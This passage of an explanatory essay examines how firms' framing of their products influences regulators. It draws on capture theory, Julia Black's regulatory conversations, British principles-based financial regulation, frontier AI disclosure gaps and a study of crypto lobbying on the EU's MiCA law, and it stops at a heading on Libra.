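# How industry framing shapes what regulators understand about AI risk

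## Why regulators depend on firms for information

Industry framing is how firms describe their products and their risks to the officials who oversee them. Most of that oversight falls to regulators, public bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits pollution. Officials learn much of what they know about an industry from the industry itself, so a firm's choice of words can affect which rules apply to it and which hazards officials look for. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars have argued for decades about how much influence this gives firms and whether the public gains or loses by it. Artificial intelligence has intensified the debate because a few companies know far more about the most capable systems than any government does.

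### What regulators need to know

Regulators start by assigning a product to a legal category, which determines which agency is responsible and what duties apply. Officials then write the detailed duties, inspect firms and act against those that break the rules, usually gently at first. *Regulation* (Picciotto, 2017), a survey of socio-legal research, describes the criminologist John Braithwaite's "enforcement pyramid", in which officials begin with negotiation and turn to heavier penalties only when it fails. Regulators also learn about firms through inspections. British workplace-safety inspections fell steeply after a government review in 2005, and Steve Tombs and David Whyte, two researchers whom Picciotto discusses, argue that the cut was self-defeating because the authorities lost the intelligence they needed to choose which firms to inspect.

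Officials have to find out how large and how likely a harm is, what causes it, what firms could do differently, and what side effects each possible rule would have. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) illustrates the problem with a run of blowouts in Firestone tyres. Before US road-safety officials could write a sensible rule, they had to work out how far heat, low pressure, poor tyre design or the vehicles themselves were to blame. The manufacturers were much better placed to know. Firms learn these things in the ordinary course of business, from their own tests and from the complaints of customers and workers. Their advantage over officials is usually greatest in knowing what they could change and what the change would cost.

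Regulators cannot easily replace firms' information with independent research. In the 1990s David Kessler, then head of the FDA, wanted proof that tobacco companies were adding nicotine to cigarettes. The agency's chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful, and Kessler got far better evidence from inside the industry. The problem is worse with a new technology, because there are no accident records to study and few experts who have never worked for the companies that make it.

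The more officials know about what an industry can do, the stricter the rules they can justify, so every firm in the industry gains if all of them stay silent. Coglianese and colleagues model this as a game and show that silence can break down when one firm could meet a strict rule more cheaply than its rivals, because that firm may profit by talking. They also argue that some closeness between an agency and a single firm can serve the public if the firm gives up information in return. To keep the model simple, they assume that a firm either discloses everything truthfully or discloses nothing. This leaves out selective disclosure and framing, which make up most real communication between firms and officials.

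### Frames and their effects

A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some features and so favours some conclusions and remedies. Strategic translation is a firm's deliberate description of a new product in terms a regulator already uses, in order to influence how the regulator treats it. In 2009, for example, the FDA stopped shipments of electronic cigarettes at the US border because it considered a device for delivering nicotine a drug product, which no company may sell until it has shown that the product is safe and effective. Sottera, an importer, replied that people used its e-cigarettes for pleasure, as they used ordinary cigarettes, and that the law should treat them as tobacco. A federal appeals court agreed in December 2010, and left the FDA its drug powers only over e-cigarettes that sellers promoted as treatments. The agency did not extend its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes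 until 2016. Sottera had not lied, but it had chosen to stress the feature of its product that led to lighter duties.

After hearing a firm describe its product, an official may understand the product better, misunderstand it, or come to prefer what the firm prefers. Better understanding is common and easy to overlook. If a new device really does work like an old one, comparing the two saves officials years of work, because they can reuse the old tests and look for the same faults.

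Even a true comparison can mislead, when a familiar word brings familiar hazards to mind and the new hazard is unlike any of them. Too much information can also mislead. In a 1978 book on regulatory strategy, Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam advised firms that if an agency asks for a damaging document they cannot lawfully withhold, they should "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material" (cited in Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011, *Rulemaking in the Shade*). An official who misses the document still wants what the public wants, but makes a worse decision. Wendy Wagner calls control gained through the volume and complexity of information "information capture."

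Industry influence goes deeper when it changes what regulators want. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. Olney wrote that such a commission would incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the industry controlled its regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter shows only that one interested observer predicted the commissioners would change their minds, not that they did. James Kwak describes a similar process as cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook through identification, status and social ties.

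### Capture and real oversight

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Its most famous theorist is the economist George Stigler, although the phrase appears nowhere in his *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries buy. Only the state has the power to coerce, and it can use that power to give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected firms to prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, since newcomers would soon claim a share of any subsidy. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

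Politicians grant industries favourable rules because parties need votes and money. An industry with a great deal at stake will supply both to get a rule, while millions of consumers who each lose a small amount have little reason to learn that the rule exists. Stigler therefore argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

Stigler's main test concerned the limits that American states put on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He estimated an equation of this form:

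weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of a rail haul) + d × (share of roads with a good surface)

Stigler expected that if economic interests set the weight limits, states with many farm trucks would allow heavier vehicles, as would states with long rail hauls, where trucks threatened the railways less. His estimates fit this prediction. The three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

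The same figures could also reflect concern for safety. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe that long rail hauls are typical of thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have chosen much the same weight limits. They also note that events soon after publication counted against the thesis. Congress and the agencies deregulated airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and industry fought many of the new environmental rules of the period. Stigler's theory also overlooks framing because it explains regulation entirely by votes and money. It can't account for an honest official who accepts a firm's description because nobody has offered another.

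Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, capture requires regulation to move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." A rule that benefits a firm is therefore not by itself evidence of capture, because officials may have made a mistake, or the benefit may be a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval. Proving that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies bear the cost more easily than small ones, so the requirement gives them an advantage over their rivals while still protecting patients.

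Carpenter and Moss concede that the stricter definition may miss real cases of capture because intent is hard to prove. They accept that risk because they think scholars and journalists find capture far too readily. The public interest is also hard to define. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This helps with railways or medicines, but much less with a technology so new that legislatures have not yet decided what they want from it.

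Carpenter and Moss describe weak capture, in which an industry reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. They also distinguish capture that creates rules from capture that loosens them. Stigler worried about industries that acquired regulation to shut out competitors, whereas the more recent worry is "corrosive" capture, in which firms get officials to weaken rules or leave them unenforced. A favourable classification can do this without changing the text of the law.

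Regulators exercise real oversight when they can check a firm's claims against other evidence and act on what they find. They may still conclude that the firm's description is correct. An agency that accepts a claim it has no means of testing has not overseen the firm properly, even if the claim happens to be true.

### How descriptions reach officials

The lawmaking process determines when a firm's description can do the most good or harm. In the United States, Congress passes broad statutes and leaves agencies to write the detailed rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before issuing the final version, which opponents can challenge in court.

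Agencies do much of the work on a rule before they publish the proposal. Courts have held that a final rule may not stray far from the proposal, so agencies try to have the text nearly finished by then. Wagner, Barnes and Peters counted the recorded contacts behind 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants and found an average of 178 per rule before the proposal was published. More than half were informal and did not answer any request for information, and these informal contacts outnumbered the later public comments by more than two to one. The count is probably low, because the agency had no duty to record early contacts.

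Before publishing its proposed rules, the EPA had 170 times as many contacts with industry as with public interest groups, according to a review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Industry then filed 81 per cent of the formal comments and public interest groups 4 per cent, and 83 per cent of the changes between proposal and final rule weakened the rule. Some of this contact was unavoidable, because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieve, and officials cannot learn that without talking to the companies that run them. The figures also do not separate out changes that corrected errors. Still, the agency heard industry's account of the facts far more often than any other, and courts reviewed only 8 per cent of the 90 rules, according to Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review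 on Agency Rulemakings*.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts almost all EU laws, usually after a public consultation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend the draft. Negotiators from the three institutions then agree on a joint text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council must both adopt it. The Commission and specialised EU agencies fill in many technical details afterwards. Firms can therefore make their case to Commission staff, members of Parliament, national ministries and finally the technical bodies. They can often do so before a definition is settled, whereas American firms with a new product often have to argue about what an old statute means.

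Firms also give regulators information through channels that run alongside rulemaking. Meetings are the most direct, and in the United States they leave few traces in the lobbying registers because the law exempts many communications that lawyers make in response to a proposed rule. Industry engineers also join officials in working groups to draft standards and guidance, where the choice of a technical term can determine what inspectors later measure. A firm that applies for approval of a product writes the dossier itself and states what the product is for, but officials have unusual leverage because they can withhold approval until the evidence satisfies them. Kessler had no such leverage over the tobacco companies, and the FDA also lacked a general power to subpoena their records.

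Officials who once worked in an industry also bring its vocabulary and knowledge to the regulator, and those who hope to work there later have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Carpenter and Moss mention a commissioner at the US communications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and later took a senior post at Comcast, a company the agency regulated. Capture is plausible in such a case, they write, but far from proven.

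### Why frontier AI makes the dependence acute

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, know what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the models did on internal tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists all three among the things that policymakers often cannot see. Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that they may publish less about a system's weaknesses so that criminals cannot exploit them, and argues for outside assessors who can examine non-public information.

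Regulators have the most difficulty seeing how companies use AI internally, because nobody outside a company can examine a model that only its own staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large developers must send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the rules leave open what developers should disclose about the systems themselves, and proposes four headings: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Until someone settles this, each developer chooses how to describe its own systems. New York requires large developers to identify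 themselves by filing a statement every two years, but California has no such register, so its officials have to work out which companies the law covers.

Companies' voluntary promises to share information add little certainty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one developer's policy for its vague commitment to "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

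Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the same imbalance lets the largest companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, because agencies cannot gather fast-changing technical knowledge and so turn to industry experts. He would rely instead on general law, such as liability for harm and fraud, and let judges adapt it case by case. The risk he describes is real, but his remedy would leave courts with an information problem too. A court can compel a company to hand over its records, which many agencies cannot do, but usually only after someone has suffered harm, traced it to the company and sued.

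## How regulators and firms agree on what a rule means

Legislatures and agencies often state duties in words such as "fair", "reasonable" or "adequate". Courts do a little of the work of deciding what those words require of a particular firm, but officials, compliance managers, consultants and trade associations do most of it, in inspections, speeches, phone calls and guidance notes. Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, calls these exchanges regulatory conversations. She defines them as "the communicative interactions that occur between all involved in the regulatory 'space'", a definition that Pink (2022) quotes to fellow regulators in *Improving regulatory language*. Firms gain much of their influence over the law through these conversations, because a firm that explains how a vague duty applies to its business is also proposing what the duty means.

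### Regulation as communication

In *Regulatory conversations* (2002), Black argues that regulation is largely communication, so understanding its inner workings requires studying that communication. She examines five contentions of discourse analysis, a loose group of theories about how people use language. Her later work on financial regulation gives practical examples of them.

One argument is that the meaning of words varies with the context and the type of text, and that people who come to use words in the same way can act together. Pink, a former Australian regulator, lists "audit", "inspection" and "investigation" among the words that agencies confuse, and the confusion gets worse when regulators have to work alongside the police. Black (2008) explains in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that lawyers and regulators can also read the same sentence differently. Lawyers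 apply canons of interpretation that courts have built up over centuries, whereas regulators ask what the rule is for and what would follow from each reading.

Discourse analysts also hold that talk creates identities that affect how people behave. When the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance until 2013, asked firms to work out for themselves how to meet general principles, it treated them as responsible partners. Firms did not always accept this role. They wanted more specific guidance and objected to doing the regulator's job, while officials did not want to become unpaid consultants.

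The third contention is that language shapes how people think and what they come to know. An official who thinks of an e-cigarette as a drug device will ask for clinical evidence, and one who thinks of it as tobacco will not, so the two will learn different things about it.

The fourth contention is that language reflects the values of the social group that uses it, and that a group with enough power can turn its own outlook into the accepted one. Black points to the accounting scandal at Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Research by the legal scholar David Kershaw suggests that British accounting regulators escaped the political fallout partly because they could present their approach as "principles-based", although the relevant British and American provisions were almost identical.

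Finally, discourse analysts hold that people can dispute and change all of these things. Even a reading that everyone in an industry takes for granted may not hold up when a new official, a court or an angry customer questions it.

Black therefore concludes, though many lawyers resist the idea, that a rule is certain only if the firm, the regulator and any tribunal share an understanding of it, however precisely it is worded. She gives the example of a regulator that wants brokers to carry out customers' orders promptly. The regulator could require them to execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. That is easy to apply, but a broker could escape it by combining small orders, and some customers would do better if the broker took longer. A more detailed rule could include definitions and exceptions, but every list leaves gaps, and at some point extra detail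 makes the rule harder to apply. The regulator could instead tell brokers to treat their customers fairly. This states the purpose and is hard to evade, but brokers cannot act on it with confidence until they know what the regulator regards as fair.

Regulators and firms can agree on a bad reading of a rule. *Regulatory Interpretation* (2010) contrasts the conversational view with a "constructive" one drawn from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that an interpreter should look for the reading that best justifies the law. Black anticipates part of this objection in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), where she writes that the parties cannot settle on any reading they like, because the goal of the principle limits the choice. In practice, though, a reading is wrong only when whoever has the final say rejects it, so Black considers the "battle for interpretive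 control" critical.

### How a vague rule gains a working meaning

The process often starts inside a firm, when managers decide that a new duty describes what they already do. One of the FSA's principles required firms to treat customers fairly, and in the 2000s the regulator began pressing firms to show they did so in every part of their business. For *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages*, Gilad (2012) coded 16 FSA speeches and conducted 50 interviews, mostly with compliance officers and other managers at large banks and insurers. The firms at first changed nothing, because they believed they were already treating customers fairly. Gilad does not regard this as a tactic, since people interpret any new demand through the categories they already have, and few managers think of their own firm as unfair.

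An official then accepts the firm's reading or contests it. The FSA contested this one, and reviewed how firms designed, marketed and sold their products and how they treated customers afterwards. Firms responded with a second reading, which treated fairness mainly as a matter of evidence, and began documenting for the regulator that their existing practices were fair. They also merged the duty with their marketing departments' existing goal of a better "customer experience". As a result, the firms' own habits did much to shape what the duty meant in practice.

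Officials can also accept a reading of a rule without intending to. British firms sold people unsuitable personal pensions for years before the FSA's predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, ordered them to review past sales. The board relied on existing duties to know the customer and give suitable advice. Critics accused it of changing the rules afterwards, since it had not acted while the sales were going on. Black notes that the board had the will and enough political support to go ahead with the review, and that a weaker regulator might have let the matter drop.

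An accepted reading of a rule becomes almost a rule itself through repetition. Companies that list on AIM, the junior market of the London Stock Exchange, must appoint an adviser who guides them on the market's rules. Those rules set no minimum proportion of shares that a company had to offer to the public, but the exchange expected at least 10 per cent, and people who worked in the market knew it. Black calls a group that shares such understandings an interpretive community. Unwritten understandings work well until outsiders arrive who do not share them, and in 2007 AIM had to restate its rules to make some of these understandings explicit.

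By this stage, other people are relying on the agreed interpretation of the rule. Consultants sell it to their next client, so competing firms' compliance systems become more alike. The FSA also began to "confirm" guidance written by industry bodies. It called such guidance a shield and not a sword, meaning that a firm could cite it in its defence but the FSA would not punish a firm merely for departing from it. Firms that have paid for systems and training based on one interpretation will resist any change to it, with some justification. Consumers rarely take part in these discussions. Officials and firms can also have such discussions before a law exists, as when EU officials discussed crypto-assets with industry in a working group.

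Gilad chose an extreme case of a vague duty, so other rules probably leave firms less room for interpretation. Most of the evidence about what happened inside the firms comes from managers whose job was to carry out the initiative, and they may have made the firms' first response sound more innocent than it was.

### Three ways the process can fail

The sociologist Lauren Edelman uses the term "legal endogeneity" to describe how regulated organisations help to produce the law that governs them. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers should do to comply. Personnel professionals filled the gap with grievance procedures and written policies. According to studies that Gilad summarises, they stressed the legal danger in their trade journals and presented these measures as a defence. Later, when civil rights law had become more controversial,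 management consultants promoted "diversity management" as a way to make workers more loyal and productive. Employers widely adopted the grievance procedures and policies, and judges came to see them as a sign of a law-abiding employer.

Two Supreme Court decisions in 1998, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, came close to writing the employers' answer into law. If a supervisor harasses a worker but does not dismiss or demote them, the employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the worker unreasonably failed to use its procedures. Edelman and four colleagues later examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures, especially when the workers who sued had little clout. The study shows that judges' reasoning changed,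 but not how many cases they decided wrongly, since some grievance procedures do protect workers.

*Let's Talk* (2019), an article on what financial regulation can learn from Edelman, identifies three conditions that encourage legal endogeneity, the process by which regulated firms shape what a law means: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants who interpret the law for firms. All three are common in finance and also present in AI, where laws that require companies to write and follow their own safety frameworks may be a new case. In such settings, firms can influence the law after it is enacted as well as by lobbying beforehand.

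In his chapter on cultural capture for the volume edited by Carpenter and Moss, James Kwak argues that identification, status and social ties can sway officials without any bribe, campaign donation or job offer. These influences matter most on complex questions where both sides have a plausible argument, because an official who cannot settle the matter on the evidence will tend to trust the person who seems more like a colleague. Engstrom (2013) contrasts accounts of this kind, in which an industry's ideas gradually take hold in an agency, with older theories based on material stakes.

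Kwak applies this idea to American finance before the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve gained the power in 1994 to restrict abusive mortgage lending throughout the market, but made little use of it until the damage was done. In 2000, Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation, with the support of senior financial officials. Many of those officials had worked in finance, admired its leading figures and shared their confidence that markets would discipline themselves. But many economists with no ties to banks also shared that confidence, and some officials may have hoped for a job on Wall Street. We can't tell from the decisions alone which of these influences mattered most, so cultural capture is the hardest of the three accounts to prove.

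Information capture, by contrast, can leave officials' beliefs unchanged. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wagner traces it to what she calls filter failure, the absence of any limit on what participants may submit. Writers who want to persuade usually have a reason to be brief. US rulemaking removes it, because officials may not ignore what they receive and the parties have strong incentives to put every argument and technical detail on the record in case the rule ends up in court.

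Groups with little money drop out as the record grows, and so do the critics who could have told officials which parts of it were worthless. Wagner writes that the party that can afford to continue need only wear its opponents down, without convincing anyone. Firms can gain this advantage without meaning to, and even when officials are determined to resist them. Agencies can also bury a weak decision in technical detail. Wagner's argument fits technical rules best, and she developed it mainly from the regulation of pollution and toxic chemicals. Her later count of contacts behind the toxic air rules, in which industry greatly outnumbered public interest groups, supports her claim about participation. The count does not establish that the amount of material changed the outcome, because the industry's arguments may have been better or its lawyers more threatening.

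The three accounts make different predictions. If Edelman is right, judges with no social connection to an industry should still defer to its practices, and should do so more as the practices spread. Kwak's account predicts that two officials with the same file and the same powers will tend to decide differently if only one of them moves in the industry's circles. Only Wagner's account predicts that industry gains influence even with hostile officials, and that limiting the length of submissions would reduce that influence. Her proposals include filters on what participants may submit and stricter judicial review of rules that attracted lopsided participation. Neither would help much with an official who already sees the issue as the industry does, or with a court that treats the existence of a written policy as proof of compliance.

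### The case for talking to firms

Regulators cannot avoid these conversations, and they often learn from them. In 2015 Black and Martin Lodge reported on a year of private meetings with British quality and safety regulators, in the magazine of carr, the LSE's risk and regulation research centre. Some had long-standing relationships with their industries, which made it easier to exchange information, spot emerging risks and learn from mistakes. Others dealt with firms they did not always consider well-intentioned. The regulators also liked themed inspections, which examine one business activity at a time and aim to build a constructive relationship with the industry. These accounts are useful, but they come from officials describing their own relationships, and an official who had gradually adopted an industry's outlook would probably describe the relationship just as warmly.

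A stronger argument rests on the number of firms a regulator talks to. Each firm knows its own practices much better than its competitors'. The FSA saw inside many firms, and it published examples of good and poor treatment of customers so that each firm could compare itself with the rest. An official who has seen many firms can tell when one falsely claims that "nobody does it that way." A regulator that oversees only a handful of firms, or only one that makes a particular product, has much less to compare.

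If precise rules replaced principles, regulators and firms would still need to discuss what the rules mean, but the discussion would change. Precise rules help against a reluctant firm. An inspector who can cite a rule giving the exact size of a fire door needs less argument than one who must explain what a safe system of work requires. Compliance staff gain the same advantage with their own managers. Black and Lodge report that both regulators and firms prefer the comfort of checklists, even where both say they want to concentrate on outcomes.

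### Principles-based regulation in Britain before and after 2008

Britain's FSA had eleven broad principles alongside several thousand pages of rules and guidance. In April 2007 it set out plans to rely more on the principles. It argued that detailed rules had failed to prevent the misselling of financial products, that principles would go out of date more slowly, and that senior managers would find them easier to understand. It also hoped that firms would pay more attention to the purpose of a rule and less to its exact wording.

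There were also other motives for adopting principles. London was competing with New York for financial business, and a McKinsey report commissioned by New York's mayor and one of its senators urged the United States to adopt principles of its own. The FSA's principles began as ten that the Securities and Investments Board issued in 1992, mainly to assert its authority over the industry's self-regulatory bodies.

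Principles had already proved useful against conduct that nobody had foreseen. Five traders at Citigroup's London office built a program that sold €12.9 billion of government bonds on several European markets within seconds, and they then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up nearly £10 million in profit, solely for breaching the principles on care and on risk management. The bank could not escape by arguing over definitions, as it might have under a detailed rule.

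The financial crisis then discredited the FSA's principles-based approach. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, needed emergency support in September 2007, and a parliamentary committee later described "a substantial failure of regulation". Critics blamed principles for a light-touch style that trusted firms to behave well, and the FSA began to call its approach "outcome based" instead. The evidence against principles themselves is weaker than the new label suggests. The committee's harshest criticism was of how the FSA judged which firms were risky, a separate matter from how officials interpreted a general duty. Black points out that detailed rules also fared badly in the crisis. She had argued in 2008 that the wording of a rulebook reveals little about how closely officials supervise firms, since a regulator can apply detailed rules leniently or a vague principle strictly.

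Payment protection insurance is a better test because the dispute was about fairness itself. Lenders sold these policies alongside loans and credit cards to cover repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job, and they sold many to people who could never have claimed. Sales continued while firms were assuring the FSA that they already treated customers fairly. The documents firms produced to demonstrate fairness did not stop the practice, much as Edelman's theory would predict where a law is vague and nobody measures results.

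The outcome differed from that of Edelman's employment cases. Many customers complained, and the charity Citizens Advice had formally challenged the market in 2005, so officials had evidence that did not come from the sellers. In 2010 the FSA told firms to take its principles into account when they dealt with complaints about past sales, even where a sale had met the detailed rules. The banks sued, arguing that the principles could not add to those rules. The High Court rejected the claim in *British Bankers' Association v Financial Services Authority* (2011). Firms later paid customers more than £38 billion, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over this part of the FSA's work in 2013.

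The case supports Black's view that everything depends on who has the final say and whether they are prepared to use it. It also illustrates the difficulty she considers most serious, which is that principles work only if regulators and firms trust each other, but officials who trust too readily will accept paperwork in place of results. If a regulator instead punishes every mistake, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves.

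Britain has kept principles-based regulation despite the financial crisis. In 2023 the FCA added a duty to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers" and told firms to monitor what happens to the people who buy their products. This gives officials more to check than the evidence of good intentions that Gilad's interviewees described, although firms still collect most of the data.

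## How crypto firms described their products to EU lawmakers

Crypto firms in the EU could make their case at an earlier stage than the British banks, which argued about what an existing principle required of them. In 2019, EU officials had not yet decided how to classify crypto products. A crypto-asset is a digital token, such as bitcoin, that people hold and transfer through a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. A token can resemble money, an investment or a voucher, and different laws apply to each. The EU set out its classification in the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which the Commission proposed in September 2020 and Parliament and the Council adopted in 2023.

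### A researcher inside the lobby

*A Framing Contest Between Institutional Actors on Crypto-Asset Policymaking in the EU* (Frausing, 2024) describes what one industry working group told officials while they were writing the EU's crypto-asset law. Frausing attended 26 of the group's meetings, totalling 114 hours, between February 2019 and February 2022, first in Brussels and then online. A lobbying consultancy organised the group, which had existed since 2015. By 2021 its members covered nearly every kind of crypto business, including exchanges, payment processors, firms that trace transactions and wallet providers, which store customers' tokens.

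At a typical meeting, the members agreed on what to say, spent about an hour with each guest, and discussed the conversation after the guest had left. The guests were usually Commission officials, members of Parliament or national diplomats. The group also wrote position papers, 15 of which Frausing collected. "We feed the regulators before they even pick up the pen," the organiser told members in July 2019. In time, officials began asking the group for meetings.

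Frausing worked for Nets, a large payments company and an early member of the group, which paid for her to take part. She told guests who she was, stayed out of the discussions and checked her notes against minutes and published reports. Still, what she learned helped Nets decide on crypto payment projects in Austria and Switzerland. The group set the agenda, and some officials simply thanked it for its views, so she recorded the firms' arguments much more fully than the officials' opinions. She had no access to the trilogues that settled the final text.

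### Four ways to describe a token

Frausing sorts the group's arguments into four techniques, which members often combined. She calls the first affordance attribution, which means attaching good or bad qualities to what a technology makes possible. Data-protection officials worried that a blockchain keeps a permanent record of payments. The firms presented this record as a way for police to trace criminals' money. They also told data-protection officials that a crypto address, the string of characters that tokens move to and from, does not identify anyone. Both claims can be true, because an exchange that knows its customers can match an address to a name. The firms stressed this ability to identify people when discussing crime and played it down when discussing privacy.

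The second technique, mimicry, applies the definitions and associations of established products or rules to a new product. The third, "value-laden information", ties a commercial request to a value that officials already hold. Many crypto firms had trouble opening bank accounts, and in July 2019 a member asked an official about the "anti-competitive behavior of banks". The member was presenting the firms' banking problems as a matter of fair competition, which the EU has long promoted. Members appealed to technology neutrality in the same way. The EU prefers rules that favour no particular technical design, and such rules would also protect Bitcoin.

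The fourth technique is what Frausing calls the "appeal to emotion fallacy". By February 2021 the group had failed to change an international rule on crypto transfers, and a member said it was "a bit sad" that the rule ignored recent progress in tracing payments. Members also warned that companies and jobs would leave Europe. Frausing found that members tended to appeal to emotion when they were short of facts. This is the weakest of her four categories. One of her main examples is a member saying it was "kind of frightening" that Bitcoin might fall outside the law, but the member said this after a meeting, so it is better evidence of worry than of persuasion. The warning about jobs is also a prediction, so officials can check it even if it arouses emotion.

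### Mimicry at work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people in the EU rights over their personal data, including a right in some cases to have it erased. If crypto addresses counted as personal data, some blockchains might be unlawful in Europe. The group therefore compared addresses to postal codes, safe-deposit boxes, bank accounts, IP addresses and places on Google Maps. A postal code shows where to deliver a letter without revealing who lives there. On this view, only the exchanges and wallet providers that knew their customers' names would have GDPR duties, and the blockchain itself would have none.

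Some of these comparisons were weak, and others hurt the group's case. A postal code covers many households, whereas a Bitcoin address usually belongs to one person or firm. Unlike the contents of a safe-deposit box, a Bitcoin address's balance and all its payments are public. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that an IP address can be personal data if the website operator has a lawful way to identify the user. A named customer's bank account number is personal data too. Frausing thinks the comparisons gave firms and officials something familiar to talk about but could not settle the issue, because European courts interpret "personal data" broadly.

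The group also tried to present tokens as "funds". The EU's main payments law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), covers transfers of funds, meaning cash, money in bank accounts and e-money. E-money is prepaid digital value that the issuer must exchange for ordinary currency on request. If tokens were funds, crypto firms could offer payment services under PSD2, and members hoped this would let them issue prepaid cards. But in January 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which advises the Commission, had reported that crypto-assets were not funds, apart from a few that qualified as e-money.

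Members looked for more helpful wording in other official texts. In March 2019 they noticed that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had mentioned funds in its definition of virtual assets. That month the European Parliament also approved a directive on payment fraud that linked crypto-assets with non-cash means of payment. The organiser thought this could "somehow be read as endorsing the fact that crypto is a payment". The argument was weak, because both texts were written to catch criminals. Such texts define terms broadly so that offenders cannot exploit gaps, and being covered by a broad definition does not imply that a product deserves the rights of a regulated payment.

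The firms compared tokens to bank money when they wanted rights, but rejected the comparison when officials proposed obligations. The FATF wanted crypto firms to pass on the names of the sender and the recipient with each transfer, as banks do with wire transfers. The group replied that this "travel rule" made no sense for crypto, because a wire transfer may pass through several institutions but a token goes directly to the user. The two positions were not necessarily dishonest, since a new product can resemble an old one in some ways and not in others, but an official who heard both had good reason to ask which differences mattered.

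### Seven frames and their outcomes

Frausing's findings describe seven competing frames, although her abstract counts six. Officials pressed four of them and the working group pressed the other three.

| Frame | Who pressed it | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Data-protection officials | Blockchains may hold personal data that nobody can erase |
| Criminal | EU ministers and the FATF | Money laundering and terrorist financing |
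| Sustainability | The EBA and Green politicians | Bitcoin's use of electricity |
| De-risking | The working group | Banks refuse to serve crypto firms |
| Global stablecoin | Central banks and G20 bodies | Private money could threaten financial stability |
| Hybridity | The working group | One token can serve several purposes |
| Economic impact | The working group | Rules may cost Europe jobs and competitive firms |

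The privacy frame had faded by 2020. Frausing credits the group with persuading officials that traceability was useful. She also says that anti-money-laundering rules override some data-protection recommendations in finance, so the frame may have faded regardless of what the firms said.

The framing of crypto as a tool for crime went back to the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. A member told Frausing that officials had suspected the attackers of paying for hire cars with anonymous prepaid cards loaded with bitcoin. Nobody proved this, but the member believed the suspicion led directly to the 2018 law that extended EU money-laundering rules to crypto exchanges. The FATF adopted its travel rule in June 2019 over the group's objections, and the EU extended its own rules on fund transfers to crypto-assets in 2023. Crypto firms therefore took on a duty designed for bank transfers, while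 most of their tokens remained outside the legal definition of funds.

"De-risking" is the practice of refusing a whole category of customers to avoid the risks that some of them bring. The organiser recalled that banks became more willing to deal with members within days of a Commission assessment that rated virtual currencies as less risky than prepaid cards. This was the organiser's own account of a lobbying success, but it explains why the group cared so much about official risk ratings. The draft of MiCA made bank accounts even more important, because it would require issuers of some tokens to repay holders in ordinary money at any time. The group asked for a guaranteed right to an account, with national central banks stepping in if commercial banks refused. Members were still raising the problem with officials in September 2021.

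### How Libra changed the argument

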